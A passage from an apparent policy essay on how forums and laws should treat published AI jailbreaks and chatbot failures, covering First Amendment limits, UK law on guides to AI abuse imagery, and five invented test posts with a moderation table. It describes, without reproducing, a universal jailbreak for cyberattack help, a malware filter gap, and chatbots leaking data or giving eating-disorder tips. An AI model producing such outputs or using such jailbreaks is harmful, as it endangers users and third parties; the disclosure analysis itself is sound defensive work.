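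The First Amendment could also limit what the government does about the models themselves, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable 5 order was "on very shaky legal ground". He also thought Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. In the story Dawn carried, export experts questioned the order because people use these models remotely, and export rules generally don't control remote access.

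Britain goes further in one narrow area. Under the Serious Crime Act 2015, possessing a guide to sexually abusing children is a crime, with a maximum sentence of three years. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would extend this to guides for making child abuse images with AI. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still considering it at the end of the year.

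This offense would apply to readers as well as authors, since someone could commit it just by saving a post. Under the 2015 law, people can defend themselves by showing a legitimate reason for possessing the material, which may protect a moderator who keeps a copy for the police. In November 2025 the government also proposed letting authorized organizations test whether AI models can produce such images. A ban on possession is easier to justify here than for jailbreaks in general, because a guide to making these images has almost no lawful use outside policing and authorized testing.

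### Five test posts

The five invented posts below become more specific, from a statement that a failure exists to a request for help against a named person.

1. A customer writes, "My bank's chatbot just told me a stranger's balance. I've reported it, but be careful what you type in there."
2. A graduate student explains in general terms why a popular chatbot's filter misses a certain kind of request for malware. The post contains no prompt, and the student hasn't told the developer.
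3. A hobbyist posts the full text of a universal jailbreak that gets help with cyberattacks from a leading hosted model. He says he reported it four months ago and never got an answer.
4. A mother posts a screenshot of a homework chatbot giving her 13-year-old tips for hiding an eating disorder. The tips are legible.
5. Somebody posts a photograph of a classmate named Dana and asks which prompt will undress her.

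| Post | Restrict | Discuss openly | Report first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bank chatbot | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 2. Filter weakness | Keep, unless a skilled reader could easily rebuild the method | Keep | Hold the details until the developer has had time to act |
| 3. Universal jailbreak | Remove the prompt | Keep, because the company had its chance | Publish the failure and the company's silence; withhold the prompt until repair |
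| 4. Homework chatbot | Blur the tips | Keep the evidence, blurred if it remains convincing | Blur the tips and send the company the original |
| 5. Dana's photograph | Remove | Remove | Remove |

The three positions disagree most about the hobbyist's post. Someone who favors restriction would remove the prompt however badly the company had behaved, because the people attackers might target did nothing wrong. A supporter of open discussion would answer that the company has had four months and that a complaint without proof is easy to ignore. Supporters of reporting first may disagree among themselves. Four months is longer than CERT/CC's 45 days or Project Zero's current 90, and companies may stop taking deadlines seriously if nothing happens when they miss one. But the hobbyist can reveal the company's silence without revealing the prompt, and CERT/CC could check his claim.

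If his prompt only made the chatbot swear, it would be on the same rung and all three groups could leave it up. A moderator may not be able to tell which kind of prompt it is without running it, which could break the developer's terms and get the moderator's account closed. The moderator could hide the prompt for a few days while somebody with permission tests it. That would inconvenience other researchers slightly if the prompt turned out to be harmless.

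The student's post is difficult for a different reason. It may need to wait if the developer doesn't know about the weakness, and readers can't tell whether the developer does. A forum could require authors to say when they reported a flaw and to whom. People could lie, but the rule would at least remind careless authors to send the report.

The mother's screenshot contains harmful advice, but she posted it to protect other children. If she blurs the tips, the post keeps most of its warning, and she can show the original to a journalist or regulator if the company denies what happened. A platform with a rule against promoting eating disorders could handle the post under that rule, without deciding anything about AI.

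A person can easily judge the request about Dana, since no version of it helps anyone protect themselves. But a filter for the word "jailbreak" would miss it, while flagging the hobbyist's post and possibly the student's.
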